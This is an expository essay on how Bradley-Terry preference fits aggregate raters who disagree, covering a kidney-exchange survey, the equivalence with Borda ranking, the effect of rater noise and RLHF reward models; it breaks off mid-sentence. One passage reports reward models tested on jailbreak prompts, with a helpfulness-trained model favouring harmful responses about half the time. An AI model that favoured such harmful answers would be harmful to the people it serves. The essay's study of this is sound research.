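# Whose preferences a learned value function reflects when raters disagree

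## From pairwise votes to one set of weights

Preference learning methods infer what people value from their choices, usually between two options. A developer collects many of these votes and fits a statistical model that gives each option one score, which software then acts on. People have used these methods to rank chess players, compare chatbots, train language models and, experimentally, decide who should get a donated kidney. The voters, called raters from here on, do not always want the same things, but the procedure still produces a single set of scores.

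### A survey about kidneys

Many patients who need a kidney have a friend or relative who is willing to donate but medically incompatible. A kidney exchange searches for swaps among these patient–donor pairs, so that each donor's kidney goes to another pair's patient. Often two sets of swaps would save the same number of people, and the algorithm needs a way to choose between them. In the United States, a committee sets priority weights. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, derived weights from a survey instead.

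The researchers recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. A first group of 100 each named four patient traits that an allocation policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not. On the "ought" side, age came up 80 times (probably helped by being an example in the question), health-related behaviour such as drinking 53 times, and general health 44 times. The next trait, having dependants, came up 18 times. The researchers kept the top three and gave each two possible values: 30 or 70 years old, one drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and either skin cancer in remission or no other major health problem. That gives eight patient profiles and 28 possible pairs. For each pair, a second group of 289 people chose which patient should get a single available kidney, for a total of 8,092 votes. The researchers then fitted a statistical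 model to the votes to get one weight per profile.

| Patient profile | Weight |
|---|---|
| 30, rarely drinks, no cancer | 1.000 |
| 30, rarely drinks, cancer in remission | 0.236 |
| 30, drinks heavily, no cancer | 0.103 |
| 70, rarely drinks, no cancer | 0.070 |
| 30, drinks heavily, cancer in remission | 0.036 |
| 70, rarely drinks, cancer in remission | 0.024 |
| 70, drinks heavily, no cancer | 0.011 |
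| 70, drinks heavily, cancer in remission | 0.003 |

The algorithm uses the weights only to break ties, choosing the solution with the highest total weight among those that match the most patients. It would therefore always match two patients from the bottom of the table rather than one from the top. In simulations of five years of daily matching, it matched about 61.7% of pairs with or without the weights. With them, it matched patients of the top profile nearly twice as often as patients of the bottom one, and almost all of the change was among pairs whose blood types make them hard to match. Freedman and colleagues presented this as a proof of concept and did not recommend using these particular weights in a real exchange.

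Under the fitted model, the chance that a rater picks one profile over another is the first profile's weight divided by the sum of the two weights. For a 30-year-old who rarely drinks against the same person drinking heavily, that chance is 1.000/1.103, or about 91%, so the model predicts that about 9% of votes (roughly 27 of the 289) will go to the heavy drinker. But when two such patients tie for a kidney, the heavy drinker never gets it. Freedman (2020) criticized the original algorithm for this in *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange*, a follow-up that learns a distribution of weights instead.

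Perhaps a 9% minority ought to lose, but the result for the next pair down is harder to accept. That pair is a 30-year-old heavy drinker (0.103) and a 70-year-old who rarely drinks (0.070), both free of cancer. The weights imply that 40% of votes favour the older patient, who also loses every such tie. The size of the majority hardly affects who gets matched. When Freedman and colleagues replaced the weights with nearly equal ones in the same order (1, 0.999, 0.998 and so on), the simulated exchange matched almost the same mix of patients.

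### The model behind the weights

The fit assumes that every option has a latent score, a hidden number for how much raters value it, and that votes are noisy signs of the differences between these numbers. The version used for the kidneys is the Bradley–Terry model. Ernst Zermelo devised it for chess in the late 1920s, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, as Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, recount. If *u* is the latent score,

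$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(u_x-u_y)}}$$

Two options with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. With a gap of 1, the higher-scoring option has a 73% chance, and with a gap of 2.27 it has a 91% chance. The kidney weights are exponentials of these scores, *w* = *e^u*, so dividing one profile's weight by the sum of both weights gives the probability that it is chosen. Adding the same amount to every score changes no prediction, so one score has to be fixed by convention. In the kidney study, the top profile has a weight of 1.

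Many papers also multiply the gap by a number β, which represents how consistently the rater chooses. A rater with β near 0 picks almost at random, and one with a large β almost always picks the option with the higher score. Pairwise votes alone cannot separate β from the size of the gaps, because doubling one and halving the other leaves every probability unchanged.

A close relative uses bell-curve noise. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone supposed that a person's impression of an option fluctuates from one occasion to the next around a typical value, and that the person picks whichever option seems better at that moment. In the simplest version in Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, all impressions fluctuate equally and, on the usual reading, independently, which gives

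$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{u_x-u_y}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve and the unit is the spread of a single impression. The same story with noise of a slightly different shape leads to Bradley–Terry. In practice, according to Hamilton and colleagues, the two models usually give very similar fits, so little in what follows hangs on the choice between them.

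To get from votes to scores, statisticians normally use maximum likelihood: of all possible sets of scores, take the one under which the votes that raters actually cast were most probable. With *n* for the number of votes for *x* over *y*, that means maximising

$$\sum_{x,y} n_{xy}\,\log P(x \text{ over } y)$$

In a small example from Freedman and colleagues, a hundred people choose between each pair of three patients. Patient *a* beats *b* by 63 votes to 37 and *c* by 72 to 28, while *b* beats *c* by 58 to 42. The fitted weights are 1.00, 0.57 and 0.40, which predict 64%, 71% and 59% for the three contests. None of these is quite right, because the model has only two free numbers to describe three results. (For the eight kidney profiles, it has seven numbers for 28 results.) But the fit does match each patient's total votes. Patient *a* won 135 votes, and the fitted model predicts 135, up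 to rounding. The totals always match in a maximum-likelihood fit, which links the method to an old voting rule, the Borda count.

An option's score therefore reflects how raters judged it against everything they compared it with, and can contradict the direct vote between two options. In an early example, Thurstone's *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values*, 266 Chicago students judged which of two offences was more serious, for all 171 pairs of 19 offences. When comparing the two directly, 56% judged homicide worse than rape, but the fitted scale ranked rape as worse because of how each compared with the other offences. Thurstone calculated the scale by adding up converted percentages, whereas a modern statistician would maximise a likelihood, and he acknowledged that the reversal might be due to unreliable data.

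These formulas have no term for who cast a vote. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists this among the model's assumptions as "no annotator effects". Fitting one Bradley–Terry model to everyone's votes, with no record of who cast which, is called a pooled fit.

### Two ways to get a split vote

The 9% of votes for the heavy drinker could have two explanations. Every rater might lean towards the light drinker but waver, and pick the heavy drinker about once in eleven times. Or about 27 of the 289 raters might firmly believe that the heavy drinker should come first, perhaps because they regard heavy drinking as an illness, and would vote that way every time.

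A 70–30 split makes the arithmetic easier. The first two rows below show the cases just described, and the third shows a complication that arises when a survey forces people to choose.

| What lies behind the votes | Votes for *x* | Two different raters disagree | One rater, asked twice, changes answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every rater picks *x* 70% of the time | 70% | 42% | 42% |
| 70% of raters always pick *x*, 30% always pick *y* | 70% | 42% | 0% |
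| 40% always pick *x*, 60% have no view and flip a coin | 70% | 42% | 30% |

A pooled fit uses only the share of votes for *x*, so it returns the same score gap of 0.85, or weights of 1.00 and 0.43, for every row. Yet in the first row everybody leans towards *x*, in the second nearly a third of people have a lasting preference for *y*, and in the third nobody prefers *y*.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous two-way votes determine the overall split but not how much of it comes from lasting disagreement or from people without a preference. Collecting more of these votes doesn't solve the problem. If two of these cases call for different responses, no procedure using only such votes can reliably choose the right one. Asking the same rater twice helps because it shows how much raters' stable leanings differ, as measured by the gap between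 the last two columns (zero in the first row, 42 points in the second). Letting raters abstain shows how many have no view.

The proof is sound, but it assumes that a rater's first and second answers are linked only by the rater's lasting views. Someone who remembers the first answer and repeats it to seem consistent would seem to hold firmer views than they do. The experiments use synthetic data, so they confirm the mathematics but don't show how real raters divide.

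Thurstone saw the problem in 1927. His law applies primarily to one observer who judges the same pair many times. He wrote that extending it to a group in which each person judges once is safe "if the group is not split in some curious way" by prejudices for or against particular features. When he applied the method to the seriousness of crimes, he called this step "a weak point in the argument" and defended it by showing that the model's predictions were close to the observed percentages. For example, when students compared seduction with forgery, the model predicted 83% and the observed figure was 82%.

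That defence is weaker than it looks, because the percentages would be exactly the same if no student ever wavered and the students' fixed opinions were scattered around the group average in a bell curve. The same is true of Bradley–Terry with its own shape of noise, so it can perfectly describe a population in which nobody makes a mistake. A good fit shows that the scatter has roughly the right shape, but not whether it comes from individuals wavering or from differences between them.

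The kidney survey does not settle this either, since each rater saw each pair once. It did record who gave each answer, and a rater who sides with the older patient in pair after pair is probably not guessing, but the pooled fit discards that information. Freedman and colleagues were aware that moral judgments are inconsistent "within and across individuals". They describe the scores as the value that participants collectively place on saving each profile, which makes sense for people with different values. But they also place the method among those that treat voting as a way of estimating an underlying truth, which assumes there is a truth about which patient should come first.

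### From votes to a language model

The same fit can be used to train a language model, with a chatbot's responses in place of the patient profiles. The usual procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters see a prompt with two responses and pick the better one. The developer then fits a reward model, typically a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number. The fit uses the Bradley–Terry formula, with that number in place of the latent score. Finally, the developer trains the language model to produce responses that receive a high reward, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

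*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says Bradley–Terry is still the most common basis for this, but warns that two reasonable annotators may disagree. The kidney case had a fixed list of eight options, whereas the reward model has to score responses that no rater ever saw, so a fairly small group of raters influences answers to questions they were never asked.

The last training step can also magnify a narrow result. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give the formula for an idealised model that training has brought all the way to its target:

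$$\text{new probability} \;\propto\; \text{old probability} \times e^{k \,\times\, \text{reward}}$$

The developer sets *k*, and a larger *k* means a weaker penalty for changing the model. Suppose a model initially gives two responses equally often, and raters split 70–30 between them. At *k* = 1, the trained model gives the favoured response 70% of the time, matching the votes. At *k* = 5, it does so 98.6% of the time. This is a sensible way to remove noise if the raters shared the same values and were wavering between the responses, but if the 30% were particular people with settled views, training has nearly eliminated the response they preferred.

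*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats Bradley–Terry as a local approximation to a complex feedback process and denies that it reduces human values to a single number. That seems a fair defence of the statistics but a weaker defence of the outcome, because the language model still trains on a single number, just as the kidney exchange still breaks ties by a single list of weights.

Each is a specification, which here means one ranking, set of weights or reward function that a system learns from many people's votes and then acts on. When the votes conflict, whose preferences does the learned specification reflect?

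## What a pooled fit computes when raters disagree

Suppose every rater votes on every pair of options and a developer fits one Bradley–Terry model to all the votes. The fitted scores will rank the options by the share of comparisons each one won, whether the raters disagree because they waver or because they want different things.

Ranking options by their share of wins is an old voting rule. Jean-Charles de Borda proposed it in eighteenth-century France for elections in which each voter ranks all the candidates. A candidate gets one point for every rival that a voter places lower, so with three candidates a ballot gives out 2, 1 and 0 points, and the highest total wins. Each point is a head-to-head win on one ballot, so the totals can be computed from pairwise votes alone. In what follows, an option's Borda score is its average win rate against its rivals.

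### Why fitted scores follow win rates

Write $p_{xz}$ for the share of raters who choose *x* over *z*, and σ for the logistic curve, so that the model's prediction for that share is $\sigma(u_x-u_z)$. Assume for now that every pair gets the same number of votes. Maximum likelihood then maximises

$$\sum_{\text{pairs } x,z} \Big[\, p_{xz}\log\sigma(u_x-u_z) + (1-p_{xz})\log\sigma(u_z-u_x) \Big]$$

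At the maximum, nudging any single score up or down brings no improvement. Take the score of option *x*. Only the pairs that include *x* respond to the nudge, and because the slope of log σ(*t*) is 1 − σ(*t*), the pair *x*, *z* responds at the rate

$$p_{xz}\,[1-\sigma(u_x-u_z)] - (1-p_{xz})\,\sigma(u_x-u_z) \;=\; p_{xz}-\sigma(u_x-u_z)$$

This is the observed win rate minus the predicted one. If *x* does better against *z* than the model predicts, that pair pulls the score of *x* up, and if *x* does worse, the pair pulls it down. The pulls have to cancel at the maximum, so

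$$\sum_{z\neq x}\sigma(u_x-u_z) \;=\; \sum_{z\neq x}p_{xz}$$

The right-hand side is *x*'s Borda score multiplied by the number of rivals. Because of this equation, fitted totals always match actual totals, as they did for Freedman's three patients.

One more step turns matching totals into a matching order. Pretend that each option also meets itself and gets half the votes. This adds ½ to both sides, since σ(0) = ½, and the left-hand side becomes $f(u_x)$, where

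$$f(t)=\sum_{\text{all } z}\sigma(t-u_z)$$

Every option now has the same function *f*, which always rises as *t* rises. One option therefore has a larger score than another exactly when its total on the right is larger, which completes the proof.

The proof does not assume that the votes came from a Bradley–Terry model, so the win rates can be any numbers, including ones that no set of shared scores could produce. The fit returns the Borda order whether or not the model is right. When the model is right, this is also the order of the true scores, but when it is wrong because raters have different values, there are no true shared scores to recover.

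The proof requires the likelihood to have a maximum. If everyone prefers one option to all the others, the likelihood keeps rising as that option's score grows, so it has no maximum. According to Hamilton and colleagues, the scores stay finite as long as there is no way to split the options into two groups so that one group wins every comparison with the other. Developers can also add a small penalty for large scores, which always keeps the scores finite. The penalty only adds a multiple of *t* to *f*, so *f* still rises and the order stays the same.

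The result goes back to Zermelo's *Die Berechnung der Turnier-Ergebnisse als ein Maximumproblem der Wahrscheinlichkeitsrechnung* (1929), a paper on rating chess players. Zermelo was mainly interested in tournaments where some pairs play more often than others. But as Glickman explains in *Introductory note to 1928*, he also proved that when everyone plays everyone equally often, the fitted strengths put the players in the same order as their total scores. Lester Ford rediscovered this in 1957. In 1963 Bühlmann and Huber showed that Zermelo's model is the only one with this property among models where the chance of winning depends only on a difference in scores. Thurstone's bell-curve model therefore does not always produce the Borda order.

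The theorem originally concerned chess tournaments, where results don't reflect anyone's values. *Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking* (Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues, 2009) connected it to voting, in a form that Halpern and colleagues describe as the closest to the modern statement. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) then applied it to RLHF, using the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a vote but is missing from the model's input. In a pooled fit, the rater's identity is hidden context, and the theorem describes how the fit averages over it.

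### How far the theorem reaches

The usual statement assumes unlimited votes, so that the observed win rates match those of the whole population. With a limited number, the same algebra gives the Borda order of the sample. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) proves this version and stresses that it depends on every pair receiving the same number of votes. Uneven comparisons can change the order, so the result can depend on who chooses the pairs.

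The kidney survey meets the conditions exactly, because every rater judged every pair and each patient profile had its own free weight. The published weights therefore rank the profiles by votes won. They imply that the 30-year-old heavy drinker won about 63% of the votes across all its pairings, and the 70-year-old who rarely drinks won about 56%. That difference decides every tie between the two, but only one of the seven pairings behind each figure compared them with each other.

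Reward models for language models are further from the ideal because a neural network cannot give each response its own free score. The same parameters produce all the scores, so changing them to fit one comparison alters others. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem by Luise Ge and co-authors about reward models that add up weighted features of a response. Such a model can score one response above another even when every rater prefers the second. This can happen because fitting adjusts the weights to get many comparisons right by wide margins, and a pair on which everyone agrees may depend on a combination of features that matters little for the other comparisons. Borda never reverses a unanimous preference, so a real reward model can do worse by its raters than the Borda result suggests.

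Siththaranjan and colleagues trained three language models as reward models on HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic. Raters judged some pairs of responses by which was more helpful and others by which was less harmful, so their votes can conflict. One model was trained on the helpfulness votes, one on the harmlessness votes, and one on both. The researchers then tested the models on 187 pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. Each pair had one safe and one harmful response. The helpfulness model preferred the harmful response 52.4% of the time, the harmlessness model 3.7%, and the combined model 25.1%.

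The combined model landed between the other two, as it would under a Borda-like compromise or almost any other kind of averaging, so the experiment doesn't show that the network's ranking was a Borda ranking. GPT-3.5 also relabelled half of the data so that the reward model couldn't guess the criterion from the prompt. The disagreement was therefore between two sets of instructions, partly followed by a machine, and not between people with different values. For language models, the theorem is best read as describing the optimum of the training objective, not how close a given network comes to it.

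### Five raters and three options

Three of five raters rank A over B over C, and the other two rank B over C over A. Each rater always votes according to their own ranking.

| Option | Wins against the other two | Average win rate | Fitted weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 of 5 against B, 3 of 5 against C | 0.6 | 0.74 |
| B | 2 of 5 against A, 5 of 5 against C | 0.7 | 1.00 |
| C | 2 of 5 against A, 0 of 5 against B | 0.2 | 0.21 |

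A is the first choice of 60% of the raters and beats each alternative with 60% of the vote, but the pooled fit ranks B first. It predicts that B will get 58% of the votes against A, when B actually got 40%. It also predicts that A will get 78% against C, when A got 60%, and that B will get 82% against C, when B got 100%. Each prediction is off by about 18 percentage points. The fit only has to match each option's total votes, and the errors cancel in those totals.

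A loses because of where each group ranks C. The three raters who prefer A to B rank it one place higher, which gives A a lead of three Borda points. The other two rank B two places above A, with C in between, which gives B four points back. The minority has more influence on the choice between A and B because its members also prefer C to A, even though nobody ranks C first.

Without C, A would have won by three votes to two, and the pooled fit would also have ranked A first. In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) use the same rankings, with colours as the options, to argue that RLHF can fail to respect the majority's preference and that adding an irrelevant option can change the winner. Whether this makes Borda a bad rule is a separate question.

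Training can then magnify the small lead. Suppose a language model initially gives A, B and C equally often, and the developer trains it on these scores with *k* = 5, where *k* is the optimisation strength in Halpern and colleagues' formula. In the idealised case, the model would give B 82% of the time, A 18% and C almost never, even though three of the five raters prefer A to B.

Keeping only the majority's choice on each pair reverses this result. According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers do this when they collect several votes on a pair, treating the other votes as noise. Here that would leave three labels: A over B, A over C and B over C. A now wins both contests and comes first. Ranking options by the number of majority contests they win is a different voting rule, named after Arthur Copeland. A team that filtered its labels this way would shift influence from the two raters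 to the three, even if it meant only to remove noise.

If each rater's choices always follow a fixed ranking, an option's Borda score is the average, across raters, of the share of other options that each rater ranks below it. A rater who thinks A is slightly better than B and one who thinks B would be a disaster contribute the same shares if they rank all the options in the same order, so strength of preference affects the score only when it changes a rater's ranking.

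That also gives raters a reason to misreport, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. If the three who prefer A falsely reported A over C over B, A would come first with six wins, ahead of C with five and B with four.

### How noise changes who wins

Real raters waver, and how much they waver can decide the outcome. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students with college admissions. Most of its customers have high incomes and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income US students pay for college. The information could determine whether the low-income minority can afford to go.

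Some invented numbers make the effect of noise visible. Say that 80% of raters score a response with the grant information 0.1 lower than one without it, and that 20% score it 1.0 higher. On average it is ahead by 0.2 × 1.0 − 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.12. Each rater votes according to the logistic curve with choice consistency β, so the pooled win rate is

$$0.8\,\sigma(-0.1\beta)+0.2\,\sigma(\beta)$$

| β | Opponents who vote for it | Supporters who vote for it | Pooled win rate | Opponents that one supporter offsets |
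|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.5% | 73.1% | 0.526 | 9.25 |
| 5 | 37.8% | 99.3% | 0.501 | 4.03 |
| 10 | 26.9% | almost 100% | 0.415 | 2.16 |
| no noise | 0% | 100% | 0.200 | 1.00 |

At β = 1 the response with the information wins. At β = 5 it is barely ahead, and at β = 10 it clearly loses. The raters' preferences are the same in every row, and so is the average advantage of 0.12.

The shape of the logistic curve explains the reversal. The curve is almost straight near zero, so doubling a small preference roughly doubles how far the probability of a vote moves from 50%. It flattens further out because nobody can vote for an option more than 100% of the time. At β = 1, both groups are on the steep part. Supporters care ten times as much as opponents, and each supporter moves the win rate 9.25 times as far as each opponent does. At β = 10, supporters vote for the information almost every time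 and can barely move the win rate any further, while opponents, who voted almost at random at β = 1, vote against it nearly three times out of four.

Opponents outnumber supporters four to one, so the pooled fit favors including the information only if one supporter offsets more than four opponents. This holds up to a β just above 5. Without any noise, every rater counts equally and the fit favors the 80% who oppose including it.

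A developer would normally regard more consistent votes as better data. Clearer instructions, more time per question and more careful raters should all raise β. But in this population, those improvements would take the grant information out of the chatbot's answers, and the developer would see only that the raters had become more reliable. (If both groups felt equally strongly and were equally consistent, the larger group would win at any level of noise.)

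Measuring strength of feeling from noisy votes also takes many votes. A win rate of 0.526 is so close to one half that it takes about 1,450 votes to put the result two standard errors above an even split. At β = 0.1, the curve is almost straight over the relevant range, so strength counts nearly in proportion, but the win rate is 0.503 and the same confidence takes about 110,000 votes.

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) gives a general limit on the damage. Suppose that every rater's latent scores lie between 0 and 1 and that all raters share the same β. The best available average score is then at most

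$$\left(\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}\right)^2$$

times the average score of the Borda winner. That comes to 1.17 at β = 1, 6.4 at β = 5 and 25 at β = 10. So with noisy raters the pooled fit's first choice is always close to the best on average, whereas with consistent ones the guarantee is weak. These are worst cases. In the grant example, the supporters could score the two responses 1 and 0, and the opponents 0 and 0.1. The averages would be 0.20 with the information and 0.08 without it, so at β = 10 the fit chooses a response that is 2.5 times worse.

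### Steadier raters count for more

So far every rater has had the same β. In practice β probably varies, if only because some people are in a hurry or are reading in a second language, and a pooled fit gives more influence to raters with a higher β.

Take two groups of equal size. One prefers *x* to *y* by 1 and the other prefers *y* to *x* by 1, so the average scores are tied. The first group has β = 4 and votes for *x* 98.2% of the time. The second has β = 1 and votes for *y* only 73.1% of the time, which leaves 26.9% of its votes for *x*. The pooled win rate for *x* is

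$$\frac{0.982+0.269}{2}=0.625$$

The fit puts *x* first. A language model that initially gave both equally often would give *x* 93% of the time after idealised training with *k* = 5.

In this example, each member of the steadier group moves the win rate about 2.1 times as far from one half as each member of the other group, so the steadier group could force a tie with only about a third of all raters. Because no rater can be more than 100% consistent, even a perfectly consistent one would count for only 2.2 raters with β = 1. A rater with β near 0 has almost no influence, however strong their preference, because their mistakes nearly cancel out their correct votes.

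This weighting arises because an inconsistent rater casts some votes for the other side. Every vote enters the likelihood with equal weight, so a developer who checked the code for favouritism wouldn't find any.

This result may even be right. The votes depend only on the product of β and the score difference, which is 4 for the first group, so they would look exactly the same if both groups had β = 1 and the first group cared four times as much. On that reading, *x* has the higher average score, by 1.5, and ought to win if strength of preference counts. On the original reading, the two options are tied.

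Asking the same people again doesn't help with this. Repeated questions can show that a rater chooses *x* 98.2% of the time, which implies that the product of β and the strength of the preference is about 4, but they don't determine either factor. A rater's votes on several pairs reveal a little more. If β is the same throughout, the votes show the ratio of that person's preference for *x* over *y* to their preference for *y* over *z*. They still don't provide a common unit for comparing two people's preferences.

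Separating steadiness from intensity requires an assumption that the votes cannot test. One option is to assume that everyone is equally consistent, so a steadier vote means a stronger preference and the group with β = 4 cares more. Another is to assume that everyone's scores cover the same range, for example from 0 for their worst option to 1 for their best. A rater who seems steadier across the board then really is steadier, and the other group makes more mistakes. The choice of assumption affects whose preferences win.

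### When the result matches average utility

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the pooled ranking agrees with the ranking by average utility if the noise is independent and identically distributed across options. Noise here means the gap between the score a randomly chosen rater gives an option at a given moment and the option's average score. It includes both moment-to-moment changes in a rater's scores and lasting differences between raters.

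"Identically distributed" means that scores spread around their average in the same way for every option. "Independent" means that how far a person's score for one option is from the average gives no information about how far their score for another is from its average. The theorem also needs a mild condition to ensure that any advantage in average score, however small, produces more than half of the votes.

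The proof compares two options, *a* and *b*, where *a* has the higher average. Because the noise has the same shape for both, the scores for *a* are the scores for *b* shifted upwards. So *a* wins at least as often as *b* against any third option, and *a* beats *b* more than half the time. Therefore *a* has the higher Borda score and, by the earlier theorem, the higher fitted score.

Thurstone's model of impressions that fluctuate equally and independently around shared values satisfies the condition, and so does the Bradley–Terry model. If raters share the same values and differ only through such fluctuations, the pooled fit finds the right order.

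When raters differ in values, the spread of their scores usually varies from option to option. They may give a plain factual answer similar scores but be far apart on a joke about religion. A rater's departures from the average also tend to be correlated across options. For example, a kidney-survey rater who believes that drinking should be irrelevant will probably score all four heavy-drinking profiles higher than most people do. In the grant example, scores for the response with the information are more widely spread and more lopsided than scores for the one without it.

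The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the two rankings can agree even when it fails. For instance, a generous rater who adds the same amount to every score breaks independence but changes no vote. What goes wrong in other cases is easiest to see in an example that Siththaranjan and colleagues constructed, with consistent raters and three options:

- 60% of raters score *a* at 10 and the rest score it at 0, for an average of 6.
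- 90% score *b* at 3 and the rest at 1, for an average of 2.8. (The 10% who give *b* a 1 are among those who give *a* a 0.)
- Everyone scores *c* at 2.

Option *a* has by far the highest average utility and beats both of the others by 60 to 40. Majority voting and average utility rank every pair the same way. But *b* beats *c* by 90 to 10, so *b* has an average win rate of 0.65, against 0.60 for *a*, and the pooled fit puts *b* first. Most of the votes that lift *b* above *a* come from people who find *b* slightly better than *c*. The pooled ranking would be the same even if the 60% who prefer *a* scored it at 1,000.

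The same researchers also simulated a larger case in which the options were numbers between 0 and 1. Every rater valued an option below 0.8 at exactly its number. From 0.8 upwards, half the raters valued an option at twice its number and the other half at zero, so the average still equalled the number. The scores from a standard pooled fit closely followed the Borda scores rather than the averages. The Borda score drops by about half at 0.8, where opinions begin to divide. The option at 1.0, the best on average, ends up level with the one at 0.45, which disadvantages the half of raters who value the divisive options.

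Giving little weight to extreme scores hurts the low-income students, but Siththaranjan and colleagues don't treat it as a defect in every setting. They warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could also be dangerous. They also prove that populations whose average scores rank the options in opposite orders can produce identical votes, so a developer who wants the average can't get it by replacing Bradley–Terry with a more sophisticated fit to the same votes.

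## The view that disagreement is error about one right answer

If raters disagree about whether a drug dose is safe, some of them are wrong. Their votes don't change how safe the dose is, but they are evidence, and a developer who pools enough of them will probably get the right answer. On this view, the single set of scores in the Bradley–Terry model estimates something real, and outvoting the minority corrects their mistakes.

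### Condorcet's jury

The Marquis de Condorcet gave the classic argument in 1785. Suppose three raters each have a 60% chance of being right, independently of one another. All three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time, more often than any single rater. With 101 such raters it is right 98% of the time, and with 289, the number in the kidney survey, more than 99.9%. If raters are worse than chance, majority voting lowers accuracy instead. When each is right 40% of the time, a majority of 101 is right only 2% of the time.

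Independence is hard to achieve, even when raters work separately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that secret ballots stop voters from influencing one another, but voters still share evidence, language and habits of thought that can mislead them all at once. Suppose raters are each right 70% of the time on four questions out of five, but on the fifth most of them are misled by a confidently stated false answer, and they are right only 20% of the time. Each rater is still right 60% of the time overall, but the majority of a group of 101 is right only about 80% of the time, and a larger group does no better.

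The theorem also requires a fact that makes one answer correct, whatever the voters think. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the central philosophical commitment of jury theorems. A question about the right dose of a drug easily meets this requirement, but the question of whether a 30-year-old heavy drinker should get a kidney before a 70-year-old who rarely drinks may not.

### Voting rules as estimates

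Condorcet's argument extends to rankings. Suppose there is a correct ranking and each voter orders any given pair correctly with probability *p*, which is more than one half. If a proposed ranking agrees with *a* of the pairwise votes and disagrees with *d* of them, the probability of seeing those votes is

$$p^{a}(1-p)^{d}$$

The most likely ranking is the one that agrees with the most votes. *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2012) recounts that Condorcet found how to identify this ranking for two and three candidates. Two centuries later, Peyton Young solved the problem for any number of candidates and showed that the solution matches a voting rule John Kemeny had proposed.

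In the earlier example, three raters ranked A over B over C and two ranked B over C over A. The ranking A, B, C agrees with 11 of their 15 pairwise votes, and B, A, C agrees with 10, so Kemeny's rule puts A first, whereas the pooled fit put B first.

Borda's rule can also estimate the truth, under a different model of how voters make mistakes. Conitzer and Sandholm prove that any rule that gives points for positions on a ballot is the maximum-likelihood estimate under some model of independent errors. For Borda with three options, their model has each voter place the truly best option first, second or third with probabilities in the ratio 4:2:1. On the five ballots, that makes B twice as likely as A to be best.

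So a developer who believes in a right answer still has to know what kind of mistakes raters make. The fact that a voting rule can be interpreted as an estimate of the right answer is also weak evidence in its favour. Some rules can't be interpreted this way if voters' errors must be independent, but Conitzer and Sandholm note that every rule can if that requirement is dropped. The interpretation also doesn't show that voters were estimating anything. They describe a rival view, in which preferences are simply people's own and voting is a way to find a compromise, and Borda's rule can be used under either view.

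### When a rater can be wrong

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters as a way to tell when the error view fits. Raters may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to decide. They may supply evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they may hold authority, as a representative group whose decision counts because of who they are. The examples below are Coyne's.

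| What raters do | Example | What a dissenting vote means |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgement | Should a chatbot sound excited or neutral? | A wrong guess about what the designers want |
| Give evidence about a fact | Is this advice on a medication dose correct? | A mistake about the fact |
| Give evidence about community opinion | Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from popular songs? | Part of the opinion the developer wants to measure |
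| Hold authority as representatives | Should a chatbot take a stance on who won the 2020 US election? | A legitimate vote for the other side |

Error correction suits the top two rows. OpenAI's InstructGPT project is Coyne's main example of extension. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. They selected raters by agreement with their own judgements, which is consistent with that goal. In the bottom two rows, dropping raters who disagree with the designers would defeat the purpose. Coyne also considers it inappropriate there to judge raters by how well they agree with one another.

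Instructions often don't make clear which standard raters should apply. InstructGPT raters had to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which could mean by company policy, by community standards or by their own judgment. Two careful raters can then disagree because they are applying different standards. Coyne suggests that such vagueness may partly explain why raters often agree so little.

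The kidney survey fits the error view poorly by this test. Reasonable people persistently disagree about whether drinking should count against a patient, and no independent standard settles the question. For such questions, Coyne allows extension or authority but not evidence. The researchers wanted the public's values rather than their own, so only authority is left. A few hundred Mechanical Turk workers have a weak claim to represent the public.

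### Giving reliable raters more weight

When there is a right answer, some raters are usually better at finding it, and weighting all votes equally wastes information. Suppose a developer knows how often each rater is right, and two options start out equally likely to be the better one. A vote from a rater who is right 90% of the time multiplies the odds in favour of that option by 0.9/0.1 = 9. A vote from a 60% rater multiplies them by 1.5. One 90% rater therefore outweighs five 60% raters voting the other way (1.5⁵ ≈ 7.6), but not six (1.5⁶ ≈ 11.4). A vote from a rater who is right half the time leaves the odds unchanged. A rater who is right only 10% of the time is as useful as the 90% rater if the developer reverses each of their votes.

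When raters' reliabilities are known, weighting their votes by reliability works as long as some raters aren't guessing at random, a weaker condition than majority voting requires, according to *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (2026). But developers rarely know the reliabilities, so they estimate them from the same votes they use to estimate the scores.

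One method gives each rater *r* a personal choice consistency:

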